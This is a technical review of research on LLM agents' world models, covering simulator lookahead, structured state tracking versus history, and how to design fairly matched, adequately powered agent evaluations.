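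A strong model still seems to need some organisation from outside. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) removed both the requirement to keep a world model and the parts of the harness designed for ARC-AGI-3. This general agent did worse than the text version, even with GPT-5.6 Sol. Having a script restart lost levels, as in the text version, instead of leaving this to the agent closed 34% to 60% of the gap, even though the agent had already read how restarting worked. Adding an instruction to stop and report when in difficulty, after which a script told the agent to continue, raised the score by another 1.4 to 7.3 points. This gain is about the size of replay checking's lead over text in most settings, though the agents also used more computation.

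Stored history may be a cheaper alternative to a program. In material for Strands Agents, its toolkit for building agents, Amazon describes a harness that keeps the full record in a log outside the prompt and lets the agent fetch the parts it needs. In the research behind it, the harness scored similarly to Schema and another world-model harness, with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. This result comes from a developer promoting its own product, but it fits Rodionov's finding that the text version was by far the cheapest way to get a high score.

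### Results on unpublished games

All the comparisons between programs and text so far use the 25 public games. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after these games, so their training data may have included descriptions or solutions. Hiding a game's name reduces this risk, but a model could still recognise the picture. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as an easier demonstration set and reserves others for claims about how well an agent generalises. Results on the public set can also be selective. For the scores in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the July announcement of Schema by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, the agent replayed any game on which it had scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and the higher score counted.

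ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tests models on a semi-private set of games that it doesn't publish. The best score on that set rose from 0.5% in March to 7.8% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol came out. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two kinds of run. In the standard run, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. In the other, it also retains its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

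| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | Notes only | Retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High effort | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra-high effort | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum effort | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With retained reasoning, GPT-6 Astra nearly reached the top score on games it had probably never seen, and ARC Prize doesn't mention requiring it to write a simulator. The notes-only runs, which resemble using rolling summaries in place of a log, scored much lower. They also cost more at every effort level because the agent took more actions.

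Even so, the model was building something like an explicit world model. ARC Prize found that it reduced unfamiliar games to logical rules and invented a private shorthand for tracking the state. In one game, its notes recorded the current level, the direction a central hub was facing, the length of each mechanism and what each control did. Marcus, who has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, takes this as vindication in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but adds that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. The notes-only scores are also a reason for caution, since the notes evidently left out some of what the model had worked out. According to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the same kind of retained reasoning.

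Smaller models have struggled more with hidden games. In the public competition, agents must run without internet access on limited hardware for at most nine hours, so their scores are not comparable with those of GPT-6 Astra. Tufa Labs, an AI research company, won with 72.56%. According to ARC Prize, Tufa's entry at an earlier stage, The Duck, wrote code freely, chose whatever representation seemed to fit, and dropped its oldest messages to make room for new ones. Its developers found that hand-built tools made the agent worse, and credited its gains to better models and to letting it see images.

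*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The agent tests its ideas with short runs of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules, hypotheses it has ruled out, and reusable scripts. This is a compromise between Rodionov's text and executable versions, since the agent uses code where it helps but doesn't have to maintain a complete simulator. Frieder credits the result to the combination of many design and training choices. No one has published a score on the hidden games for a version of either entry that replaces these notes with a full simulator. Rodionov has a matched pair of agents ready to test but no access to those games.

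## Do agents use predictions of what their actions will do?

An agent can also predict without writing a program, by asking a language model what would happen next. This is called lookahead. The agent's model proposes an action, a simulator predicts the resulting observation, and the agent either takes the action or chooses another. The simulator may be the same model with a different prompt or a second model trained on recorded games. Either way, the simulator works as a dynamics model whose rules are in the network's weights.

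Suppose the agent in the three-room house has just taken the key in the kitchen and proposes "open chest". If the simulator predicts the reply "There is no chest here", the agent can switch to "go east" and save a step. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the chest opens, the agent wastes one step and learns of the error from the game's reply. Wrong predictions do more harm when the agent plans several moves on predictions alone, because each prediction builds on the one before.

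### Errors over several steps

If each prediction is right with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, $t$ predictions in a row are all right with probability $p^t$. At 95% accuracy per step, ten steps are all right about 60% of the time and twenty steps about 36%. To get all ten steps right 90% of the time, the simulator needs about 99% accuracy per step.

*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) measured this build-up of errors. In one small simulated world, a language model got 60% of single predictions wrong, and its simulations stayed correct for only about two steps. In another world, they stayed correct for about eleven. None of its 24 twenty-step simulations matched the real outcome exactly, whereas programs of the kind described in the last section matched it in all 24 cases. Worlds with several actors are harder still. *From Single-Actor Environments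 to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested models on Diplomacy, a board game in which all players move at once. After five simulated steps, most models almost never predicted the whole board correctly.

A planner can make a simulator's errors more harmful by searching for plans that the simulator predicts will succeed. Suppose one plan in a hundred works, and the simulator predicts success for that plan and for 5% of the others. About six plans look successful, so a planner that picks one of them at random will choose the working plan only about a sixth of the time. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as planners exploiting the errors in their simulator.

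However, not every error matters. *From Word to World* trained small models as simulators, using 40,000 recorded games each for ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 for WebShop. Agents then played entire games inside the trained simulator, and the researchers replayed the same actions in the real environment. The table shows results with Qwen2.5-7B as the simulator. The last column is the success rate of the replayed actions divided by the agents' success rate when they played in the real environment from the start.

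| | Single predictions exactly right (%) | Replayed success relative to real play |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9 | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.6 | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6 | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1 | 0.67 |

In TextWorld, the simulator often described the same outcome as the game in different words, so its measured accuracy is too low. In WebShop, the simulator had to invent search results. When the simulation started from real results instead, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld depended on starting the simulator with a full description of the world, which can include the contents of closed drawers. An agent that has just entered an unfamiliar house could not give its simulator that description.

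The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) recommends prioritizing short planning windows and frequent replanning with real feedback over improving single predictions. Most of the agents below follow this advice and look only one step ahead.

### A perfect simulator that agents rarely used well

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do with predictions that are always right. The agents had a simulator that exactly copied the environment in four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling through holes, pushing boxes onto targets, finding their way through 3D rooms and moving objects with a robot arm. At each turn, an agent could try an action in the copy or carry it out for real. The table shows averages over the four tasks.

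| | Tasks in which the agent used the simulator (%) | Success without simulator (%) | Success with simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66 | 42 | 38 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6 | 35 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 |

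Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator. GPT-5 gained 12 points on the frozen lake and 8 at pushing boxes, but lost 3 at navigating rooms. No model improved at navigating rooms, although the simulator would have let an agent see around corners before moving. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on every task.

To find out why, they had GPT-4o sort the cases in which simulation helped or hurt. The most common failures in the interactive tasks were loops and over-planning, in which agents kept simulating and revising without making progress. Other agents misread the simulation results or lost track of the goal. Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, though this may be partly because they called it more on tasks they found hard.

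Qian and colleagues also gave the models a video generator to help with questions about pictures. GPT-5 never used it. When other models used it, they mostly tried to confirm a single guess, and a wrong guess could produce a convincing picture of the wrong answer. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several guesses and comparing the results with what the agent has observed.

The design of the test may account for some of the loss. In the published algorithm, each simulation uses one of the agent's limited turns, so an agent that simulates often has fewer left to act. The history also mixes simulated and real results, with only a label to tell them apart. The study did not include Claude or Gemini models, or any model newer than GPT-5.

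### One prediction before each action

Predictions may help an agent more if the harness determines when to request them. In *From Word to World*, the harness used the trained simulator only for the checkout in WebShop, which ends the episode and cannot be undone. The agent simulated each purchase before making it, bought the product if the simulator predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping.

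| Success (%) by maximum number of checks | 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

All seven models tested did better with checks, but the gains for the strongest were only a few points and shrank when the agent could check up to 50 times. *From Word to World* attributes this to the way repeated checks change the agent's prompt and behaviour. Another reason could be that if an agent keeps proposing products, it will eventually propose a wrong one that the simulator accepts. The simulator was also trained on recordings that showed whether each purchase succeeded, so it gave the agent a way to evaluate products that it otherwise lacked. The gain may therefore have little to do with the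 simulator's ability to predict the next page.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *COMAP*, trained the agent to use predictions at every step. The agent drafts an action, a simulator predicts the result, and the agent keeps or revises the draft. Training has three stages:

1. The agent learns from expert demonstrations, and the simulator learns from recorded transitions.
2. The agent learns when to revise. The researchers return the environment to an earlier state and continue from there twice, once with the agent's draft and once with the expert's action. If the expert's action leads to a better result, the agent learns to switch to it.
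3. Both continue to learn as the agent plays. A second copy of the simulator, which sees what really happened, grades the first copy's predictions word by word. While the simulator is still unreliable, the agent often sees the real next observation in place of the prediction.

Across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld, WebShop and a test of tool use, Qwen3-8B averaged 72.1% with CoMAP, 69.5% with the best earlier lookahead method and 55.2% with ReAct after training on expert demonstrations. The smaller Qwen3-4B averaged 60.2%, 51.5% and 42.4%. When Liu and colleagues removed the predictions in ALFWorld, success fell by 9.8% for the smaller model and 24.1% for the larger one, more than when they removed any other part of CoMAP. The larger model's drop was nearly as large as CoMAP's lead over the trained ReAct agent in ALFWorld.

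The trained agent also revised sensibly. Between 87% and 93% of the revisions that looked useful did help, and only 8% to 11% of revisions turned a successful draft into a failure. Training therefore seems able to reduce the misuse that Qian and colleagues found. But CoMAP's second stage needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. It also compares the two attempts by their success or reward, even though Liu and colleagues present CoMAP as a way to improve without external rewards.

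Larger models gained from lookahead without any training. When GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro predicted the results of their own actions before choosing, their average scores rose by about three points. As with note-taking, the extra model call alone could explain a gain of this size.

### More accurate predictions, similar success

Better predictions do not necessarily lead to better play. WorldEvolver, the method in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), improves a simulator during use without retraining it. It stores every real transition and retrieves the five whose actions share the most words with the proposed action. When a prediction is wrong, another model call compares it with the real observation and writes a general rule. Later evidence raises or lowers the rule's score, and the harness drops rules whose score falls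 to zero.

The agent sees a prediction only if the simulator is confident enough. The confidence score is

$$q = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the simulator gave to the $i$-th of the $n$ tokens it wrote. If it gave every token a probability of 0.9, $q$ is 0.9. This measures confidence, not accuracy.

With Gemma-4-26B as the simulator, the share of predictions that exactly matched the real observation rose from 3.6% to 52.9% in ALFWorld and from 0.4% to 51.6% in ScienceWorld. The table shows how this affected two kinds of agent. ReflAct is a variant of ReAct that reflects on its state and goal before acting. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in any of five attempts.

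| Success (%) | ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-26B | ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | ScienceWorld, GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 23.9 | 44.4 | 49.3 | 65.6 |
| ReAct with WorldEvolver | 26.1 | 52.2 | 50.8 | 63.3 |
| ReflAct | 26.1 | 42.2 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| ReflAct with WorldEvolver | 27.6 | 50.0 | 47.0 | 63.3 |

The weaker model gained seven tasks out of 90 in ScienceWorld, and the other differences are two to four tasks. For GPT-5.4-mini, the confidence intervals overlap in every column. Two earlier lookahead methods usually did worse than using no simulator, by as much as 19 points.

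Another test in the paper shows that prediction accuracy and task success are only loosely connected. Clearing WorldEvolver's memory before each recorded game reduced exact matches in ScienceWorld from 51.6% to 20.7%. Clearing it before each task lowered success by only about one point, although the agent could still build up memory over its five attempts. A wrong prediction does no harm if the agent would have chosen the same action anyway, or if it can recover once it sees the real result.

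The simulator also gets no feedback on actions the agent rejects. If the agent decides not to open a drawer because of a prediction, the drawer's contents never appear in the log. WorldEvolver partly addresses this by making a new prediction for whichever action the agent finally takes, so that it compares a prediction and a result for the same action. But if a false warning always led the agent to reject an action, the simulator would never get the result that could correct the warning.

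### Searching further ahead with facts

In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues (2025) have the agent simulate several moves ahead. After each episode, a language model extracts short facts, such as the position of a hole in the ice. The method then replays the episode in the simulator and keeps a fact only if it makes the predictions more accurate. This check is weak because each fact is tested on the same episode it came from.

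In the next episode, the agent considers up to four actions at each point and looks up to three moves ahead, which can mean 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 simulated moves for one real one. It scores an action as

$$Q = r' - \lambda + \gamma \hat V(o')$$

where $r'$ is the predicted reward, $\lambda$ a small cost per step, $\hat V(o')$ the estimated value of the predicted next observation, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The table gives the total reward over 300 steps. CrafterMini is a small game of gathering materials and making tools.

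| Total reward | Frozen lake | CrafterMini | ALFWorld task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and lookahead | 31.8 | 150.3 | 21.3 | 22.9 | 19.5 |
| Facts only | 20.2 | 149.7 | 4.7 | 15.5 | 10.6 |
| ReAct | −265.2 | 92.0 | 12.6 | 12.8 | 12.5 |
| Lookahead only (Tree-of-Thought) | −56.2 | 51.4 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

On the frozen lake and in CrafterMini, the facts brought most of the improvement over ReAct, and lookahead added little or nothing. In ALFWorld, facts alone did worse than ReAct on two of the three tasks, while facts and lookahead together came first on all three. But the confidence intervals for the combination, about eight to twelve points either way, included ReAct's average each time. Lookahead without facts was worse than ReAct everywhere except on the frozen lake. Searching with a simulator that lacks facts, such as where the holes are, mostly compounds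 the simulator's errors.

### Imagined results that the agent treats as real

Even an agent with no separate simulator makes predictions as it reasons. Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, call this an implicit world model and study what happens when it goes wrong. In their example, an agent tries to open a door, assumes it is now open, and plans to walk into the next room. When that fails, the agent may keep reasoning as if the door were open.

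Their remedy, Hybrid-WM, adds a small neural network trained on real transitions. The network predicts what each available action will change and how risky it is. The agent sees the most promising and the riskiest actions, chooses one, and writes down the state it expects. The harness then compares the two predictions:

$$C = \frac{\text{items that both expect to change}}{\text{items that at least one expects to change}}$$

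If the agent predicts that the door will change and the network predicts that nothing will, $C$ is 0 and the agent has to reconsider before it acts. If both predict that only the door will change, $C$ is 1 and the agent takes the action. The score doesn't measure whether they predict the same change, so $C$ would still be 1 if the agent predicted that the door would open and the network predicted that it would lock.

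In the main experiment, success rose from 66.8% to 83.8%, and the share of items whose state the agent predicted wrongly fell from 20.5% to 7.9%. But most of these runs did not use a language model. To save money, Song and Cai replaced it with software that imitates how often GPT-4o-mini makes each kind of mistake. When they ran GPT-4o-mini itself on the same four kinds of task, wrong predictions fell from 17.6% to 3.5%, but the agent already completed every task without help. In another test, where GPT-4o-mini had to follow links in a database of facts, success rose from 83.3% to 87.2% and token use rose by about 75%.

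The experiments therefore show that a second opinion can correct an agent's false expectations, but they provide much less evidence about whether those expectations cause real agents to fail. The agents also received the full, correct state after every action. The door problem should be worse in a partially observed world, where the next observation may not mention the door. Song and Cai acknowledge that their results may not hold in such worlds.

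### A state that doesn't fit in a prompt

The simulators described so far all receive their information before they predict. This fails in a company's computer system, where the state may include millions of records. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulator look up the information it needs. To predict the reply to "cancel this order", it can read the order, then the customer's account, then the policy that applies to that account. It can make up to six such read-only queries and use Python to work out the exact text of the reply.

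A simulator that chooses its reads one at a time can use each result to decide where to look next. Suppose a prediction depends on a chain of three lookups, each leading to one of ten records. Following the chain takes at most four reads. There are 1,000 possible chains, and Li and colleagues prove that a simulator choosing all its reads in advance needs a number of reads roughly proportional to that total.

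To choose between plans, the agent simulates up to 16 attempts and picks the one that looks best. Only that attempt counts in the real environment. The tasks cover customer service, everyday apps and office software. The average success rate was 40 percentage points higher than with a simulator that predicts from a single prompt, and 12 points higher than with one trained for the purpose. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 16 attempts at retail customer service, the success rate was 89.5%, compared with 19.3% for the single-prompt simulator.

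These are the largest gains from any simulator in this section, but the main results compare simulators only with one another, not with an agent that acts in the live system and keeps the real replies in its history. The simulator is worth using only where such an agent would do worse, for example because a mistaken deletion can't be undone.

The other experiments differ on both points, as the table shows.

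| | What the agent cannot see | Compared with an agent that reads its history? |
|---|---|---|
| *From Word to World*, checkout test | Products and pages it hasn't opened | Yes |
| Qian and colleagues | Rooms out of view, in one task of four | Yes |
| CoMAP | Closed containers, other rooms, unopened pages | Yes |
| WorldEvolver | Closed containers and other rooms | Yes |
| Holt and colleagues | Holes in the ice, contents of containers | Yes, with ReAct |
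| Hybrid-WM | Nothing | It receives the current state instead |
| Li and colleagues | Most of the records | No, only with other simulators |

CoMAP and WorldEvolver come closest to directly comparing lookahead with history in a partially observed world. CoMAP's large gain required training the agent to use predictions, while WorldEvolver left the agent unchanged and gained little with the stronger model.

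## How much of the reported gain comes from the representation itself?

When an agent with an explicit world model beats an agent that reads its history, the two usually differ in several ways. Suppose the harness for the three-room house makes an extra model call after every step to update the table, repeats the goal above the table and removes the log from the prompt. If this agent opens the chest more often, the gain may come from the table, the extra call, the repeated goal or the shorter prompt.

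| Rival explanation | Control that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| Extra model calls | The other agent gets the same number of calls and spends them on a plain recap |
| Extra reasoning | Both agents get the same token allowance |
| A reminder of the goal | The harness repeats the goal in the same place in every prompt |
| A shorter prompt | The other agent reads recent history, or a recap, of the same length |
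| Knowledge built in by the designer | Both agents get the same rules and action lists, on tasks the designer hasn't seen |
| Information leaked from the simulator | The state contains only what the agent has observed |

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluation with matched budgets among the field's central open problems.

An extra call also lets the agent reason more, as when Wong and colleagues' agents drew their own maps. A fair baseline should therefore make the same extra call and use the same number of tokens to write plain notes. Turning on more reasoning is a poor substitute because it doesn't always help. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 50 questions about long conversations, scoring 84% with reasoning off and 76% with it on, a drop that could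 be due to chance.

Recent history of equal length is the obvious control for a shorter prompt, and the programs of Chittepu and colleagues beat it by 10 points. But this control is weak when the evidence appears early in the history. *RENDER* (2026) compared a structured packet of evidence with about the last 800 words of a conversation, on 500 questions. The packet scored 50% to 82%, depending on the model, and the recent words scored 8% to 12%. The paper attributes the gap mostly to truncation, which removed the turns containing the answers. A plain summary is a stronger control because it can keep early facts.

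Parts of the harness unrelated to the representation can also produce a gain. In *MemPlan*, removing the component that turns planned steps into commands the game accepts led to more invalid actions, and an agent that reads its history could use such a component too. The embedding model is a less visible example. In *MemDelta* (Wang, 2026), Mem0, which stores extracted facts, scored 72.7% on 88 questions, while a system that searched the original conversation scored 61.4%. Changing only the search system's embedding model raised its score to 73.9%, so Mem0's 11-point lead had apparently come from better embeddings.

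Unequal information can be just as hard to notice. In Peng's test with Claude Opus 5.5, a coding agent that searched the conversation scored 99%, against 95% for the same model with the full text in its prompt. Six of the seven questions that only the agent answered correctly depended on turns with photos, whose captions were in the agent's file but not in the prompt. On the 88 questions without photos, the two differed by one answer. The same problem would arise in the house example if a simulator filled in the table and listed the key before the agent had opened the drawer.

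### A state tracker against plain recaps

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison with several of these controls in *When Users Change Their Minds*. They turned 125 tasks in coding, maths, database queries, tool use and writing into conversations in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. For example, a user might ask for a program in one language, then switch to another. The agent has to satisfy the final version of the request.

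StateForge uses a language model to keep a list of the requirements that still apply. After each message, this tracker deletes whatever the user has replaced or withdrawn, along with any conclusions that depended on it. The harness inserts the list between the old conversation and the newest message, so the agent still has its full history. A final check can make the agent answer again if the format is wrong.

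Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.367 out of 1 without the tracker and 0.467 with it, a gain of 0.100 (95% interval 0.030 to 0.171). Zhang and colleagues then reran StateForge against two plain recaps that used the same number of calls and the same token budget.

| | Average score | Difference from StateForge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| StateForge | 0.428 | – |
| StateForge without the final check | 0.393 | −0.035 (−0.101 to +0.030) |
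| Generic recap | 0.403 | −0.025 (−0.100 to +0.048) |
| Neutral recap | 0.441 | +0.013 (−0.060 to +0.087) |
| Exact list supplied by the experimenters | 0.551 | +0.123 (+0.044 to +0.202) |

The intervals for the difference between the tracker and each recap include zero, but they are too wide to show that the tracker and the recaps are equally good. The tracker could be 10 points better than the generic recap or 9 points worse than the neutral one. StateForge's score also fell by 0.039 between the first experiment and the rerun, which is more than its difference from either recap.

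The agent did clearly better with the exact list, so it helped to know exactly which requirements still applied, and errors in the tracker's list were lowering its score. This doesn't show that the list format helped, because an equally accurate recap in ordinary prose might have done as well. The exact list may also have contained a little extra information. Zhang and colleagues could recover the final request from the conversation in 95% of the cases they checked, so in the rest the list may have settled something the conversation left open.

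Even with the exact list, the agent scored far below the 0.778 it reached when it got the final request in a single message. Conversation length explains little of this gap, since in another test, conversations with the same number of turns scored 0.734 without changes and 0.469 with them. The old requirements seem to keep influencing the agent while they remain in the prompt, which is a reason to replace the history once the state is reliable.

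The hidden state here is what the user wants, and it differs from the state of a house in three ways:

- The user announces every change. In a house, objects can move while the agent is elsewhere, and the agent has to search for things nobody has mentioned.
- The agent answers once, at the end. In a house, an error in the state can send the agent to the wrong room and change what it sees next.
- The state is itself a goal, so the experiment cannot separate tracking the state from repeating the goal.

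Another experiment shows the size of the last effect. The agent used tools to complete 100 tasks, such as ordering deliveries. Its average score was 0.594 when the simulated user asked for the result without repeating the request, and 0.720 when the user restated the request in full. Restating the request therefore added about as much as the exact list had added in the main test. A map or an inventory could do better or worse against such a reminder than the list of requirements did.

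### Other comparisons with matched budgets

Fan and colleagues found a clearer advantage for structure. They changed the one call in which a memory system answers a question. In their version, the model first writes up to 250 words on how each relevant fact changed over time, with turn numbers, and then answers under fixed rules (for example, a later value replaces an earlier one). In the control, the model also writes up to 250 words of relevant information before answering, but without the histories or the rules. The table averages results over six memory and search systems, each tested on 60 questions per benchmark.

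| Questions answered correctly (%) | Memory system alone | With plain notes | With structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateMemBench, Qwen3.5-9B | 16 | 30 | 58 |
| StateMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 | 50 | 71 |
| LongMemEval, Qwen3.5-9B | 26 | 23 | 41 |
| LongMemEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 | 46 | 48 |

Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench to provoke errors about outdated facts, and their rules target those errors, so some of the advantage on this benchmark may come from the designers' knowledge of those errors. For the same reason, they treat a related system's results on it as an upper bound. On LongMemEval, which other researchers built, the structure still helped the small model by 18 points, but 19 of the 21 points the stronger model gained came from plain notes. This may overstate the benefit of plain notes, because the model that wrote them could read the conversation's transcript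 as well as what the memory system had retrieved.

Wang's *MemDelta* also compared plain notes with the record itself, on 500 questions about conversations of roughly 115,000 tokens. GPT-4o-mini scored 50% with the full text and 47% with passages retrieved from it. It scored 42% with its own notes, which it kept by topic in up to 4,096 tokens, overwriting outdated facts, though this was measured on only the first 100 questions. Notes did especially badly on questions that combined several conversations. Whether the full text beat retrieval depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 14 points higher with the full text than with retrieved passages, while Claude Sonnet scored 31 points lower with the full text, often replying that it had no such information.

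The test in *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of these to a physical world. A simulated robot tours a building, then answers questions or plans actions from memory alone. Every version of the robot has the same recorded tour and written notes, and the experimenters vary what else it stores. Gemini 3.7 Flash completed 39% of the 53 tasks with notes alone, 60% when it also had long descriptions of the camera images, 70% with the images themselves, and 75% with the images plus a graph of objects and their positions.

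The robot completed three of the 53 tasks with no memory and all of them when given the necessary facts in writing, so the tasks need memory and the model can use it. The graph lists only objects the robot has seen, which prevents the most obvious leak. But it takes their exact coordinates from the simulator, while an image shows them only roughly. The graph's five-point gain may therefore come partly from more precise information rather than from the graph format.

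### A fair test

A fair test of an explicit world model needs at least five agents, all given the latest observation, the goal and the same list of valid actions.

| Agent | What else it reads |
|---|---|
| Full history | Every earlier observation and action |
| Recent history | The latest steps, up to 200 words |
| Plain recap | Up to 200 words of free text, which the model rewrites after each step |
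| Structured state | A table of up to 200 words with fixed fields, which the same model rewrites after each step |
| Oracle state | The same table, which a program fills in correctly from what the agent has seen |

Every agent would get two calls per step. The two history agents and the oracle agent would spend the extra call on free reasoning about the next move, with the same token limit as the recap. The structured-state prompt should get no more tuning than the recap prompt.

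Comparing the structured state with the plain recap measures what the format adds. The oracle shows how many more points the agent could gain from a correct table, as the true map did in *Theory of Space*. Comparing recent history with the full log shows the effect of shortening the prompt alone. These agents replace the log, so a second version of the experiment should keep it beside the recap, the table and the oracle table to test whether old text interferes with a correct state, as the remaining gap in StateForge's test suggests it can.

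The experiment should include a weaker and a stronger model, and short and long episodes of perhaps 20 and 200 steps, for a total of 20 combinations. A strong model may already handle a short log so well that none of these formats improves its results. Conclusions from one model also may not apply to another. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the ranking of coding agents reversed when the model changed. *BudgetBench* (2026) proposes a similar protocol for models that run on local computers. It fixes the model, the task and the prompt size, and changes only the memory method.

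### How many episodes it takes

Agents' scores vary enough between runs that small experiments can easily mislead. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of 12 agent configurations ten times on the same 500 coding tasks. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. If each agent is run only once, a five-point gain could therefore come from run-to-run variation alone.

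Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both agents the same tasks and analysing the difference on each one. The number of tasks needed to detect a true difference $d$ is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, V}{d^2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the per-task difference. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For five points, $d = 0.05$ and $n \approx 3{,}136\,V$. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, offers a rule of thumb that $V$ is close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate.

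| Success rate of the weaker agent | Tasks, if both agents get the same ones | Tasks per agent, if they get different ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 780 | 1,560 |
| 70% | 660 | 1,250 |
| 90% | 280 | 430 |

StateForge's comparison with the recaps had 125 cases. Judging by the width of its intervals, that gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 points. It would have needed about 560 cases to have the same chance of detecting a five-point difference.

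Few benchmarks have 780 tasks, but running each task several times also reduces the noise. Chittepu and colleagues ran 254 tasks three times, and their interval for the difference between the program and the full history was about 3.6 points either way, just narrow enough to detect a five-point difference. Repeats help less when some tasks truly suit one agent better, because rerunning the same tasks doesn't reduce that variation.

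These numbers are minimums. Tasks set in the same room or generated from the same template are not independent, and accounting for this made the margin of error 1.1 to 3 times as wide in Miller's examples from reading and maths benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a 2025 position paper, warns that the usual formulas understate uncertainty on small benchmarks. Testing whether the table's advantage over the recap is five points larger for the weaker model takes about twice as many tasks, because that comparison combines the noise from two differences.

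At a 50% success rate, testing all 20 combinations would take about 15,600 episodes. If that is too many, running only the plain recap and the structured state in all four settings would take about 6,200 and would still test the effect of the format itself. The oracle can be tested on a smaller sample, since its gain over StateForge was large enough to see with 125 cases.
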